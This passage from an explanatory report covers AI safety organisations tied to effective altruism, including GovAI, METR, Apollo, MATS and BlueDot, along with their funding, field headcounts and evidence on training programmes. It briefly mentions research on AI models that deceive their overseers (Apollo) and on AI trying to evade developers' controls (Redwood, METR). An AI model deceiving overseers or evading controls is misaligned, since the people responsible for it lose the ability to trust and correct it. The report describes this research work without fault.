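
Leaving Oxford solved the administrative problem but created a conflict of interest, because Dafoe planned to keep co-leading GovAI while working for DeepMind. A reader of the announcement asked how GovAI could then study the regulation of AI companies impartially. GovAI replied that anyone with a clear conflict would not take part in the decisions it affected. It later published rules on conflicts of interest and said that it was not then accepting money from private companies. According to GovAI, its leader is now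 Ben Garfinkel, who had worked with Dafoe at Oxford.

GovAI relied mainly on Open Philanthropy for funding in its early years as an independent organisation. The EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* records nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, just over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $170,000 from EA Funds, so Open Philanthropy gave about four-fifths of the three funders' total.

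GovAI's research on "cooperative AI" led to a separate $15 million foundation, and its former researchers have taken jobs in governments, think-tanks and the leading AI companies. Earlier, in 2012, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the administrator of Bostrom's institute, helped to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and became its first executive director.

### A project outgrows its parent

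Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 to work on the theory of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Beth Barnes, also a safety researcher from OpenAI, built up a second team at ARC, called ARC Evals, to test what the most advanced models could do. The two teams had less and less reason to share an organisation, because testing required engineers, access to unreleased models and constant contact with the companies that make them, while the theoretical work required a few mathematicians and a lot of patience.

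According to METR's *Updates*, ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it became a standalone non-profit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR now studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and it reviews some companies' own reports on the risks. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reported that METR had 30 staff in April 2026. In August, METR reported that it had secured about $71 million in funding commitments in half a year.

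METR is a spin-out, but its tie to the movement is looser than GovAI's. Its parent was a charity founded by a former OpenAI researcher, and METR doesn't mention effective altruism in its account of its mission. Its first large funding came from the Audacious Project, an initiative based at the conference organisation TED. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, and it doesn't name Coefficient among its donors. Some of its money comes through the movement's network, though, from Longview Philanthropy and on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation. The link through staff is stronger. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that METR has hired people from Coefficient, Longview and 80,000 Hours.

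METR also has stricter rules about donors than most of the field. It takes no money from AI companies, although they give it a great deal of free use of their models. It can't accept donations from employees of the leading companies either, which rules out much of the fortune that other organisations hope to receive from Anthropic's staff.

### A sponsor houses a start-up

Rethink Priorities, which runs the EA Survey, has also been a fiscal sponsor, as Effective Ventures was for 80,000 Hours and others. The founders of a sponsored project decide what to work on and can start as soon as someone agrees to fund them.

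Apollo Research began in London in 2023 with Rethink Priorities as its sponsor. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had worked with Epoch, which Rethink Priorities also sponsored, and had then trained at MATS, a research fellowship. Apollo set out to test whether AI models would deceive the people overseeing them. Its researchers had a plan and funders but no institution, and Rethink Priorities could provide one without hiring them for its own research.

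Founders in this field are in a hurry. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. A founder who feels this urgency won't want to spend the first six months on paperwork.

Apollo and Epoch were both legally part of a movement organisation at first, but their founders brought the ideas and ran the work, so "linked organisations" describes them more accurately than "spin-outs". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, by contrast, grew out of a team of Rethink Priorities' own researchers who were already working on AI policy.

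### A student initiative becomes a programme

MATS, originally short for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars, started in the winter of 2021–22 as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a collaboration between students and faculty. The organisers matched a handful of newcomers with Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, who supervised their first attempts at alignment research. They were trying to fix a shortage of supervisors, since many students wanted to work on AI risk but few professors studied it.

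Some years earlier, Bostrom's institute had attracted many job applicants, but Sandberg says that they often seemed too narrowly focused and uninterested in connecting their research with other people's. In 2018 the institute launched a two-year programme for promising young researchers, which might have become the field's main training ground if Oxford had not frozen hiring in 2020. MATS did not answer to a university faculty and could add mentors and scholars as fast as donors would pay for them.

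Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes the main programme as 12 weeks of full-time research with a mentor from a major lab, with up to a year more for some scholars. MATS pays each scholar $1,250 a week and provides another $2,000 a week for computing.

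MATS, which began as a student project, now also trains founders. Its newer residency pays up to 30 researchers a year between $155,000 and $285,000 to follow their own research plans for six months to two years. In one of its three tracks, residents can go on to raise money and launch an organisation. Apollo came out of MATS before this track existed.

### The money comes first

GovAI, METR and MATS all had people doing the work before they became independent. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) began instead with a grant from Open Philanthropy, which promised it $55 million over five years. It opened in Washington in 2019. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and had earlier worked at Bostrom's institute. Helen Toner, who became its director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy.

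Washington had many think-tanks but few analysts who understood both machine learning and national security. A new centre usually hires a few people and publishes something before looking for more funding. Matheny could offer multi-year jobs before his centre had published anything, and could recruit data scientists and translators of Chinese documents as well as policy analysts.

CSET is clearly a linked organisation, as it never belonged to a movement body. Much of its work is on subjects such as chip exports, AI talent and military technology, which interest the government whether or not AI could end humanity. A commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) claimed, citing someone he trusted, that well under ten of CSET's researchers focused on safety. If that was right, Open Philanthropy had funded an institution with a much broader focus than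 existential risk.

Redwood Research is closer to the movement. Its founders in 2021 included Buck Shlegeris, who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute. Redwood looks for ways to use powerful AI systems safely even if those systems are trying to get around their developers' controls. Open Philanthropy gave it more than $9 million in 2021, when Redwood had published very little. Open Philanthropy was betting on Redwood's staff, much as Karnofsky had said philanthropy should. Coefficient has since given Redwood far larger sums.

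### Twelve organisations

The table gives the evidence for each label in its "origin" column. For organisations with many donors, it lists the most important funder at the time shown.

| Organisation | Start | Origin | Function | Main funder | Type | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2000 | Yudkowsky's group, older than the movement | Campaigning against superintelligent AI | Private donors | Linked | Active, mainly in advocacy |
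| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Bostrom's institute at Oxford, later a neighbour of the Centre for Effective Altruism | Research on existential risk | Open Philanthropy, from 2017 | Linked | Closed since 2024 |
| GovAI | 2018 | Team at the Future of Humanity Institute | Policy research and fellowships | Open Philanthropy, to 2022 | Spin-out | Recruiting fellows for 2027 |
| CSET | 2019 | Founding grant to Georgetown | Analysis of technology and security | Open Philanthropy | Linked | Active at Georgetown |
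| Alignment Research Center | 2021 | New charity led by a former OpenAI researcher | Theory of alignment | Private donors | Linked | Running an open research challenge |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | New charity with a large grant in its first year | Safe use of untrusted AI | Coefficient | Linked | Expanding with Coefficient's support |
| Constellation | 2021 | Redwood's shared office in Berkeley | Workspace and fellowships | Coefficient | Spin-out | Active |
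| MATS | 2021 | Stanford student and faculty initiative | Training researchers | Coefficient | Spin-out | Taking up to 30 residents a year besides its scholars |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | New charity led by Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher | Research and advocacy | Open Philanthropy | Linked | Active |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | Outside founders with Rethink Priorities as sponsor | Tracking AI progress | Coefficient | Linked | Active, with funding renewed for three years |
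| Apollo Research | 2023 | Outside founders with Rethink Priorities as sponsor | Testing models for deception | Open Philanthropy, in its early years | Linked | Active |
| METR | 2023 | Team at the Alignment Research Center | Testing AI agents and reviewing safety claims | Audacious Project and many others | Spin-out | Raised $71 million in six months |

Some people in the table reject the movement's label. Hendrycks credits an 80,000 Hours programme with steering him towards AI safety but denies being an advocate for effective altruism. His organisation has still taken millions of dollars from the movement's main funder. "Linked" describes that relationship without implying anything about his beliefs. The grants alone do not make his centre an effective altruist organisation, but it belongs in a history of where the movement's money went.

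Yudkowsky's institute is an awkward case for a different reason. It is older than the movement, so it can't have come out of it.

### Why so many, and why so small?

The technical groups listed in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* average nine full-time staff, and more than half have five or fewer. These figures include a few large teams inside companies and governments, which raise the average.

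The main reason is that donors will fund small groups. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient, points out that American government agencies have little interest in alignment research, so most organisations depend on donors who are already worried about AI. Those donors often fund a particular person and plan, so a researcher with a promising idea can apply for money without first persuading a department or an employer, and a second researcher with a slightly different idea can do the same. Some programmes now pay people to become founders. Besides the MATS residency, Larkin lists the five-month Astra Fellowship at Constellation, which is partly for people who want to start an organisation and pays $8,400 a month.

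Shared offices give small AI safety groups some of the advantages of a large institute while letting each keep its own director and budget. A team of four can't easily run a canteen, a seminar series and a reception desk, but it can rent desks in a building that has them. METR works in a co-working space in Berkeley alongside other AI safety groups, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*, is one floor above, according to The Star. The London Initiative for Safe AI plays a similar role and houses LASR Labs, a 13-week research programme.

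Sandberg's story of the 308 emails is about one faculty, but other researchers told Transformer about more general obstacles in universities. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, said that until recently most academics considered people who worried about existential risk from AI "very fringe", which would give young researchers little encouragement to build an academic career on the subject. Pay is another obstacle, since an average doctoral student in computer science gets about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

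Adam Gleave, who founded the non-profit FAR.AI, adds that universities aren't built to support the enormous cost of training a leading model. This explains why much of the work moved into companies, but less about the non-profits. A charity with nine employees can't train a leading model either, and METR can test such models only because their makers give it access. But a charity can hire more quickly and publish without approval from a company's communications department.

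Slow universities can't be the whole explanation, though. About a quarter of the groups on the 2025 list are at universities, including Berkeley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Peking University, and CSET has operated inside a university from the start. A large grant to a willing university can evidently work, and Oxford may have been an unusually bad host for an institute that wanted to move fast.

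### Closures

Of the 70 technical groups on the list, 67 are described as still active. The exceptions are the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Samuel Bowman's alignment group at New York University. Bowman's group wound down in 2024, after he had moved to Anthropic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute still exists but gave up most of its technical research that year. Its leaders no longer expected the research to succeed in time, so they turned to persuading governments and the public to stop the development of superintelligence.

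A survival rate of 67 out of 70 is higher than one would expect for organisations this young, and it is probably an overestimate. The list's compiler searched the web in 2025, and he could easily have missed a group that closed around 2019 after 18 months and took down its website. The list is therefore a better guide to which organisations survived than to how many failed.

Lightcone, the team that runs LessWrong, closed its shared workspace in Berkeley in March 2023, a few months after FTX collapsed. It did so because its leaders had come to doubt that helping this network grow was good for the world, not because of a lack of demand.

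The low closure rate is weak evidence that the organisations are doing well, because charities can last too long. A research charity's failures are hard to see, and it can continue for as long as one funder believes in it, whereas a company with a product nobody wants eventually runs out of money.

### How many people work on AI safety?

The best-known estimates of how many people work on AI safety are 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Both come from the same author, but other pages often give the wrong years. He confirmed the dates in a comment on the forum thread *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*. He counts full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on AI safety count as one.

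| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year in the 2025 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | about 300 | about 600 | 21% |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | about 100 | about 500 | about 30% |
| Total | about 400 | about 1,100 | not given |

The growth rates look too low for the totals, since going from 400 to 1,100 in three years requires growth of about 40 per cent a year. The mismatch arises because, for the 2025 version, the author assumed that every organisation had always been as big as it is now. Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers on the list, so the model includes 30 in 2010, when it was founded. This makes the early field look bigger than it was and its growth slower. A reader who remembered 2015 guessed that at most 30 people worked on existential risk from AI at the time. The model has about 50, and the author agreed that this was too high.

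Comparing the two totals directly overstates growth, because some of the people added in the 2025 count worked for organisations that already existed in 2022 but that the first count had missed. Growth was probably between the model's rates and 40 per cent.

The headcounts are rough. The author looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he calls an "intuitive guess". Readers found some counts too low and others too high. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI thought it had about 18 technical staff, while the list had 10. Another researcher, at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, said perhaps a quarter of its 25 people worked on the relevant risks. After complaints about the 2022 count, the author cut his figure for Epoch from 10 to 4.

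The larger errors probably make the total too low. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, because the author kept discovering people who had been in the field for some time. The reader calculated that if this pattern continues, the true technical count for 2025 could be 50 to 100 per cent higher than the estimate of about 600, or between 900 and 1,200. The count also leaves out most academics who work on AI safety but describe their work as something else, such as language model research.

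Even the highest of these figures is small next to the industry. OpenAI alone had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by the time of the 2025 count. The safety field has very likely grown since that count, because Coefficient has sharply increased its spending on AI.

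## How did BlueDot Impact grow, and does its training work?

BlueDot Impact runs free online courses for people who want to work on the risks of advanced AI. By late November 2026 more than 10,000 people had taken one, according to BlueDot's About page. That is several times the number who work in the field.

### From a reading group to San Francisco

In 2021 Jamie Bernardi was running a casual reading group in Cambridge, England, on technical AI safety papers. Newcomers couldn't follow the discussion and didn't return, while experienced members kept having to explain the same basics. Dewi Erwan noticed the problem and started working on a beginners' curriculum with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge. Erwan had been executive director of Effective Altruism Cambridge, according to Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022). *First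 Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022) introduces Ngo as a former DeepMind research engineer who had since joined OpenAI.

Ngo posted his curriculum in October 2021. It started with an optional week on machine learning, then covered ways AI could cause harm and ways to train it safely, and ended with a project. Pour (2023), a podcaster who took the course, says David Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge, also helped create the courses. *AI Governance Course* announced a companion course on policy, which took two to four hours a week for 11 weeks.

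Bernardi had spent four years working his way into the field and thought other people needed a faster route. He had left a job at a sound-recognition company to do safety research, which he planned to continue while running the courses. Bernardi (2023) recalls in *Jamie Bernardi* that demand for the courses grew so sharply that they displaced his research. He, Erwan and Will Saunter founded BlueDot in August 2022 with a seed grant from a foundation.

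Besides teaching about AI, the team behind BlueDot Impact had run an introductory course on alternative proteins, which are substitutes for conventional meat and other animal products. When BlueDot Impact announced its launch on the EA Forum, it said it wanted more people working on "some of the world's most pressing problems" and didn't single out AI. Some readers focused more on the name, because a Canadian company that tracks infectious diseases was already called BlueDot and the new organisation also planned to teach biosecurity.

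In 2023 BlueDot added courses on AI governance and biosecurity and moved to London. ChatGPT had by then made AI safety a public issue. Before the British government's summit at Bletchley Park that November, BlueDot was teaching the officials working on AI regulation. It began running courses every month in 2025 and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. It no longer lists a course on alternative proteins.

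BlueDot's descriptions of itself vary a good deal. The table draws on its website at two dates, its undated post *Startup studio*, and an undated profile it placed on a job board.

| Description | People trained | Staff | Money raised | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Startup studio* | thousands a year | 5 | $34 million | not given |
| Website, July 2026 | over 5,000 | not given | $35 million | London |
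| Job-board profile | over 7,000 | not given | not given | not given |
| Website, late November 2026 | over 10,000 | 20 | $71 million | San Francisco |

The number of people trained probably didn't double between July and November. BlueDot's own history gives 400 participants for 2022, 900 for 2023 and 3,500 for 2024. If these are yearly figures, they add up to 4,800 before the monthly courses began, so the July total was probably out of date. If they are running totals, BlueDot trained about 6,500 people in less than two years. For 2022, the history describes BlueDot's first AI safety course, with 400 participants, but a later analysis calls that year's course the second and reports 342 offers of a place.

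Most of BlueDot's funding came from Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* records a grant of £300,000, and its *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* records one of about $2.5 million over two years. Open Philanthropy then recommended $25.6 million over three years, according to Good Ventures. These sums make up about four-fifths of the $35 million that BlueDot reported in July 2026.

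BlueDot now also runs in-person programmes and awards grants. By early 2026 it had given $50,000 in rapid grants and wanted to triple that, according to a post listed in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026). By late November it had awarded $12.6 million in grants of all kinds, including money for people changing careers or starting projects. It planned to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year.

BlueDot Impact's *A BlueDot incubator v1* partly explains this change. More people want to work on AI safety than existing organisations can absorb, so BlueDot thinks people need to start new ones. It tried inviting the best participants from one of its courses to an incubator week, and it has looked for founders to work on stockpiling protective equipment for pandemics.

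This is hard to reconcile with BlueDot's other main claim, that the field must grow from about 2,000 people to 100,000 by 2030. If employers can't hire the people who already want jobs, training more people will achieve little until there are more employers. Grants and incubators are a sensible response, but the number of people trained is then a poor measure of BlueDot's success.

### What happens on a course

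Applicants describe their background, their experience of AI safety and their career plans. In 2022, two staff members spent two weeks reading the applications. By 2024, software was assessing them against set criteria and sorting successful applicants into groups.

Each group has about eight people and a facilitator. According to BlueDot Impact's July 2026 description, members spend two or three hours a week reading, then meet online for a two-hour discussion. Most courses take five weeks or five full days. BlueDot once had to send last-minute messages to its contacts to find enough facilitators. It now employs Teaching Fellows, who each lead five to ten groups and have to run a mock discussion before BlueDot hires them. It also breaks up groups with poor attendance so that the people who turn up have someone to talk to.

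The older alignment course ended with a project. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reports that 67 per cent of participants attended the eighth session and 50 per cent completed a project, up from 36 per cent in the previous round. BlueDot rated 56 per cent of the submitted projects as high quality, so roughly 28 per cent of participants produced a high-quality project. The project is now a separate 30-hour course for people who can code, with weekly mentoring from an AI safety expert.

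BlueDot supports participants' careers through the course, which ends with a personal action plan, and through an alumni directory, a Slack workspace and networking events. It also tries to place its most promising participants in jobs at AI companies, governments and non-profits, and may give them a grant while they make the move.

Most people start with AGI Strategy, a 25-hour course that needs no technical background. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* lists the units and main readings as they stood in November 2026:

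1. *The race to AGI* covers what is at stake as companies compete to build AGI, and why competition makes it hard for them to coordinate. The case study is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.
2. *Drivers of AI progress* looks at what has made AI better so far and how progress could speed up once AI helps to build AI. Participants read Benjamin Todd's case for AGI by 2030, one of METR's risk reports and the forecast *AI 2027*.
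3. *Pathways to harm* covers losing control of AI systems, a few people gaining extreme power, and biological weapons. Participants then weigh the arguments and form their own view.
4. *Strategies for the AGI transition* compares plans for avoiding these outcomes, especially one called *AI 2040: Plan A*. The readings include criticisms of it, one of them by Ngo.
5. *Start contributing* asks participants to choose an area and write an action plan. They read a list of initiatives from Coefficient Giving, BlueDot's largest known funder, and use a template by Erwan.

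BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* says staff interviewed more than 50 AI safety experts before redesigning the courses. The experts disagreed widely. Those most worried about bad actors suggested central government control of AI training, while those most worried about concentrated power preferred decentralised training and a more resilient society.

The syllabus reflects this kind of disagreement, which is mostly between people who already think that AGI is coming and could be very dangerous. Judging by the titles on Montréal's list, no main reading argues that the danger is overblown. That omission would be serious in a university course on AI. It matters less in a course that openly recruits people to work on the problem, but participants who leave more worried have heard mostly one side.

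### Local groups and the movement's name

AI Safety Montréal is an independent group that teaches BlueDot's curriculum, following BlueDot's guidance for such groups. It teaches 10 or 12 people on five Monday evenings, with discussions in English or French. BlueDot provides the readings and exercises, and the local group finds a room and a facilitator and chooses who takes part.

Student groups have used the material in a similar way for years. A resource page from the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) linked organisers to the alignment and governance curricula, including a version in which participants do all the reading during the session. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes an eight-week course that also has no work outside meetings. The course shares its name with BlueDot's early courses but has its own syllabus. Many people have therefore probably studied some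 version of the curriculum without being counted in BlueDot's totals.

BlueDot grew out of effective altruism. Erwan had run the movement's Cambridge group, the founders announced their organisation on its forum, and the movement's largest funder paid for most of the expansion. The movement's opportunities board has also advertised a BlueDot course, *AI Alignment Fast-Track*. In its 2026 descriptions of itself, however, BlueDot says it is building "the workforce that protects humanity" and doesn't mention effective altruism. Professionals who care about AI but don't know the movement may find this more inviting. They could also take the course without realising how much of its reading and funding comes from one network.

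### The 2022 cohort

BlueDot's best evidence that its training works is a follow-up of the people it accepted in January 2022. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports 342 offers from 450 applications, or about three-quarters. Staff judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. Two years later they searched for everyone online, sent out a survey and found that 123 were working on it roughly full time, which is 36 per cent, though BlueDot gives the figure as 37.

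Of the 105 new workers, 85 had already said they wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans. BlueDot thinks the course helped them find good jobs sooner and do better work. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course.

The course cost about £440 per student, or £150,000 in total. That is roughly £1,400 per additional worker if it produced 105 of them, and about £7,500 if it produced 20. Even £7,500 would be very cheap, since many donors would pay that for a career spent on a problem they consider urgent.

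This result is less certain because the staff decided for themselves who counted as working on AI safety and who would not have done so without the course. They also published no response rate for the survey. They didn't reliably know who had attended, so some of the 123 may have done very little of the course. However, they counted everyone who received an offer, which avoids the common trick of leaving out people who drop out.

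ChatGPT also came out ten months after the course began, and by the usual estimates the field grew by about 700 people between 2022 and 2025. Many people who were interested in January 2022 would therefore have found work in the field by 2024 whether or not they took a course. If both figures are roughly right, 105 of those 700 people came from this one group. The course may have been extremely influential, or it may have attracted people who were already about to enter the field.

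Other factors also shaped the participants' careers. Someone might take the BlueDot course, spend three months at MATS and then join Apollo. BlueDot and MATS would each count the job as a success, and a donor who added up their results would count one researcher twice.

### A quarter of graduates

BlueDot Impact now makes a different claim on its home page, that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". Thomas-Walters (2026) points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role, give the number of graduates or explain its method.

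The claim's terms need defining because its most obvious meaning is hard to believe. If a quarter of the 10,000 people BlueDot has trained worked full time on AI safety, that would be 2,500 people. In an October 2026 podcast on BlueDot Impact's blog, Erwan estimated that two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well. BlueDot's alumni would then make up nearly the whole field, including the parts that are older than BlueDot. More likely, "impactful roles" covers much more than full-time AI safety work, "graduates" covers far fewer people than BlueDot has trained, or the figure comes from one unusually successful group.

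BlueDot was more careful in its *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*. Staff tried to identify strong participants by attendance and facilitators' recommendations, but they called these measures "highly lossy proxies for impact" and said they knew of impressive people whom both measures had missed.

### MATS and ARENA

MATS and ARENA, a London programme that teaches machine learning for safety work, take far fewer people than BlueDot, spend more on each person and publish fuller results.

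Longterm Wiki summarises a survey of people who took part in MATS between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Of the roughly 157 people asked, 72 (46 per cent) answered, and 78 per cent of those, about 56 people, were working on AI alignment. The share among everyone asked could have been anywhere from 36 per cent, if nobody who ignored the survey was working on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. It was probably between these extremes, but the published figure alone can't narrow the range much further.

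MATS also asked whether alumni would have published their research without the programme, and 78 per cent of respondents said this "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. Combining the two answers makes the result look stronger than it is, because "possibly" is a much weaker claim than "probably". According to Thomas-Walters, 30 per cent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have found another way into the field.

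A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and suggests treating the results as an upper bound. Of the 18 respondents in the most recent group, 17 reported a link to an AI safety organisation and all 18 reported a link to a leading AI company. The two categories overlap, so the survey can't show how alumni divide between charities and companies.

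In the same survey, 32 people said MATS had helped by improving their research or technical skills, which was the most common answer, while 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV may only help someone get a job ahead of somebody else, unlike better skills, which let her do research she couldn't do before.

ARENA's seventh round ran for five weeks in January and February 2026, with 29 participants and about 370 applicants. Participants rated their own skills out of ten before and after the programme. Their average rating rose from 4.5 to 7.9 for testing language models, and from 3.7 to 7.0 for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They thought learning the four weeks of taught material on their own would have taken more than nine weeks. ARENA surveyed everyone on the last day, so no replies are missing,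 but it was too early to learn much about their careers. Four people were in hiring processes for technical safety jobs, 24 were applying or planning to, and one was already working on alignment part time.

ARENA participants' confidence that technical AI safety was the right career rose only from 8.3 to 8.7. ARENA chooses people who are already likely to enter the field, so it can't do much to persuade them, and it aims instead to make them useful sooner.

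| | BlueDot, 2022 | MATS, early groups | ARENA, seventh round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 342 offered places | 72 replies, 46% of those asked | 29, all surveyed |
| Main result | 36% in AI safety, up from 5% | 78% of respondents working on alignment | 4 in recruitment, 24 applying or planning to |
| When measured | about two years after applying | months to years later | on the last day |
| Comparison group | none | none | none |

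Costs per career change are difficult to compare. MATS now spends $39,000 on each scholar's stipend and computing over 12 weeks, before any spending on staff or offices. For an earlier ARENA round, one reader cited a £245,895 grant from Open Philanthropy and four people who had found work in AI safety, which would be about £61,000 per job, though others probably found jobs later. ARENA's fourth round had 33 participants, so a grant of that size would be about £7,500 per person. BlueDot looks far cheaper per career, but much of the difference could come from counting careers two years later instead of immediately. A few hours of discussion a week also can't replace months of supervised research, and someone may well need both.

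### What would have happened anyway?

Suppose a programme admits its 100 best applicants, and two years later 40 of them work in AI safety. Of the next 100 applicants, whom it narrowly rejected, 30 also work in AI safety. The programme can truthfully report a 40 per cent placement rate, but most of those 40 would probably have entered the field without it.

| How to count | People | Cost per person |
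|---|---|---|
| Everyone now working in AI safety | 40 | £12,500 |
| Only the excess over the rejected group | 10 | £50,000 |
| After subtracting six whose employers would have hired someone equally good | 4 | £125,000 |

The second row corrects for *selection*. Programmes choose talented people who are already interested, and such people tend to succeed anyway. One blogger who took a BlueDot course had already left a job hoping to find AI safety work. The third row corrects for *displacement*, which earning to give was also meant to avoid. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement makes the field bigger only if it passes both tests.

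Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 training programmes and found that none had published a comparison with a control group, such as rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had specified its measures of success before a cohort started. She estimates these programmes have received at least $70 million. She quotes Bernardi, who wrote in 2024 that people take such courses because they are already interested, so "you'll never know the counterfactual".

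Bernardi is right that talking to participants can't settle the question, but programmes also have records of the applicants they rejected. Thomas-Walters proposes using these in a *regression discontinuity* study. Reviewers score each applicant, and the programme accepts everyone above a cutoff. Applicants just above the cutoff are usually very similar to those just below it, because a different reviewer could have swapped them. If the chance of working in AI safety 18 months later jumps sharply at the cutoff, the programme probably caused the jump. Researchers can check careers and publications online, so the study doesn't depend on survey responses. They would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the scores.

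Small sample sizes are a practical obstacle. Even a simple comparison needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 40 and 30 per cent, and a regression discontinuity needs more. A study of the programme in the example, with 100 people on each side, would probably be inconclusive. To reach 350, ARENA would need to combine about a dozen rounds, and MATS, which now makes about 120 offers per round, would need three. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests pooling data from several programmes.

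BlueDot trains enough people to run the study alone, but its curriculum is public and its courses run often, so a rejected applicant can read the material, join a group like Montréal's or apply again next month. Comparing rejected applicants with accepted ones would measure the value of getting in sooner and having BlueDot's facilitators and contacts, but would miss most of the value of the curriculum. The study would also need enough rejected applicants close to the cutoff, and BlueDot rejected only 108 people altogether in 2022.

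A study of applicants just above and below the cutoff also gives little evidence about the best participants. Someone who selects applicants for ML4Good, another training programme, said in a reply to the audit that the top three in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that these people are also the most likely to succeed without help. This is plausible but untested, and it may not hold for people who found organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, says that Apollo would not exist without MATS.

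A lottery among qualified applicants would measure the average effect more directly. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that the world may have only a few years before AGI, that the program's mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they work with, and that results would take 6 to 18 months. These are reasonable objections to a lottery at MATS, but as Thomas-Walters pointed out, they don't apply to a study that uses old scores, because nobody would have to accept a different applicant or wait for new results.

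Kidd also said that Coefficient has investigated MATS in detail but never published its findings. These investigations may be good, since a grantmaker can inspect private records and judge the quality of research better than a general evaluator could. But outsiders can't check the reasoning, and other programmes can't learn from it. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing its own assessment, and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next intake.

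### More recruiters, or more staff for AI companies?

Field-building appeals to anyone who thinks in terms of counterfactual impact, because persuading two people as capable as yourself to work on AI safety does more than working on it alone. But if they each recruit two more, and so on, nobody ever does the research. This worry has some basis in practice. In October 2026 BlueDot published a post called *If you are awesome at technical work, do talent*. Erwan is also a mentor at MATS, where he focuses on attracting more people to AI safety, according to MATS's *Dewi Erwan*.

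ARENA's results suggest that most trainees don't do this, since 28 of its 29 participants wanted full-time technical jobs. The field may also lack recruiters. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who found shortages of senior mentors, experienced managers, field-builders and grantmakers. Żurek estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026 alone. If she is right, another good field-builder may be more useful than another junior researcher.

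Her review is less encouraging for introductory courses. MATS received about 2,200 applications for about 120 places in its summer 2026 round, and some people who finished BlueDot's early courses complained that they did not know what to do next. BlueDot is trying to fix this by turning towards founders, grants and experienced professionals, but it has not published results showing whether this works.

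The other complaint is that the training supplies AI companies with staff. In *Agrippa's Shortform*, an EA Forum member asks why they keep meeting "so many damned capabilities researchers", meaning people who make AI more powerful. BlueDot advertises that hiring managers at all the major AI companies recruit from its community. ARENA acknowledges that safety and capabilities work require largely the same skills, so it favours applicants who seem likely to choose safety.

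Defenders can reply that someone has to do safety work where the most advanced models are, and that Anthropic or DeepMind would otherwise fill the same posts with people who worry less about the risks. But if the companies would have filled the posts anyway, BlueDot's graduates have displaced other candidates, and BlueDot can claim credit only for the difference between its graduates and the people they displaced. Whether safety staff end up speeding up AI development is a separate dispute.

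BlueDot could answer much of this criticism with information it may already have. In its 2022 analysis, it counted only work done for the sake of AI safety, but it didn't say how many of the 123 were researchers, recruiters or company employees. In its current claim about "impactful roles", it doesn't even make clear whether a graduate has to work on safety to count.

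## What part did the movement play in OpenAI and Anthropic?

The movement's ties to the leading AI companies are older than its training programmes. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and took a seat on its board, and three of the movement's biggest donors later helped finance Anthropic. Critics also point to shared houses and old friendships, but these personal connections don't show who made which decisions.

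### OpenAI's founding

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In its announcement (OpenAI, 2015), Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that human-level AI could benefit society enormously, and perhaps damage it just as much "if built or used incorrectly". They didn't mention extinction. They wanted a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. They planned to publish their research and wanted to spread AI as broadly and evenly as possible.

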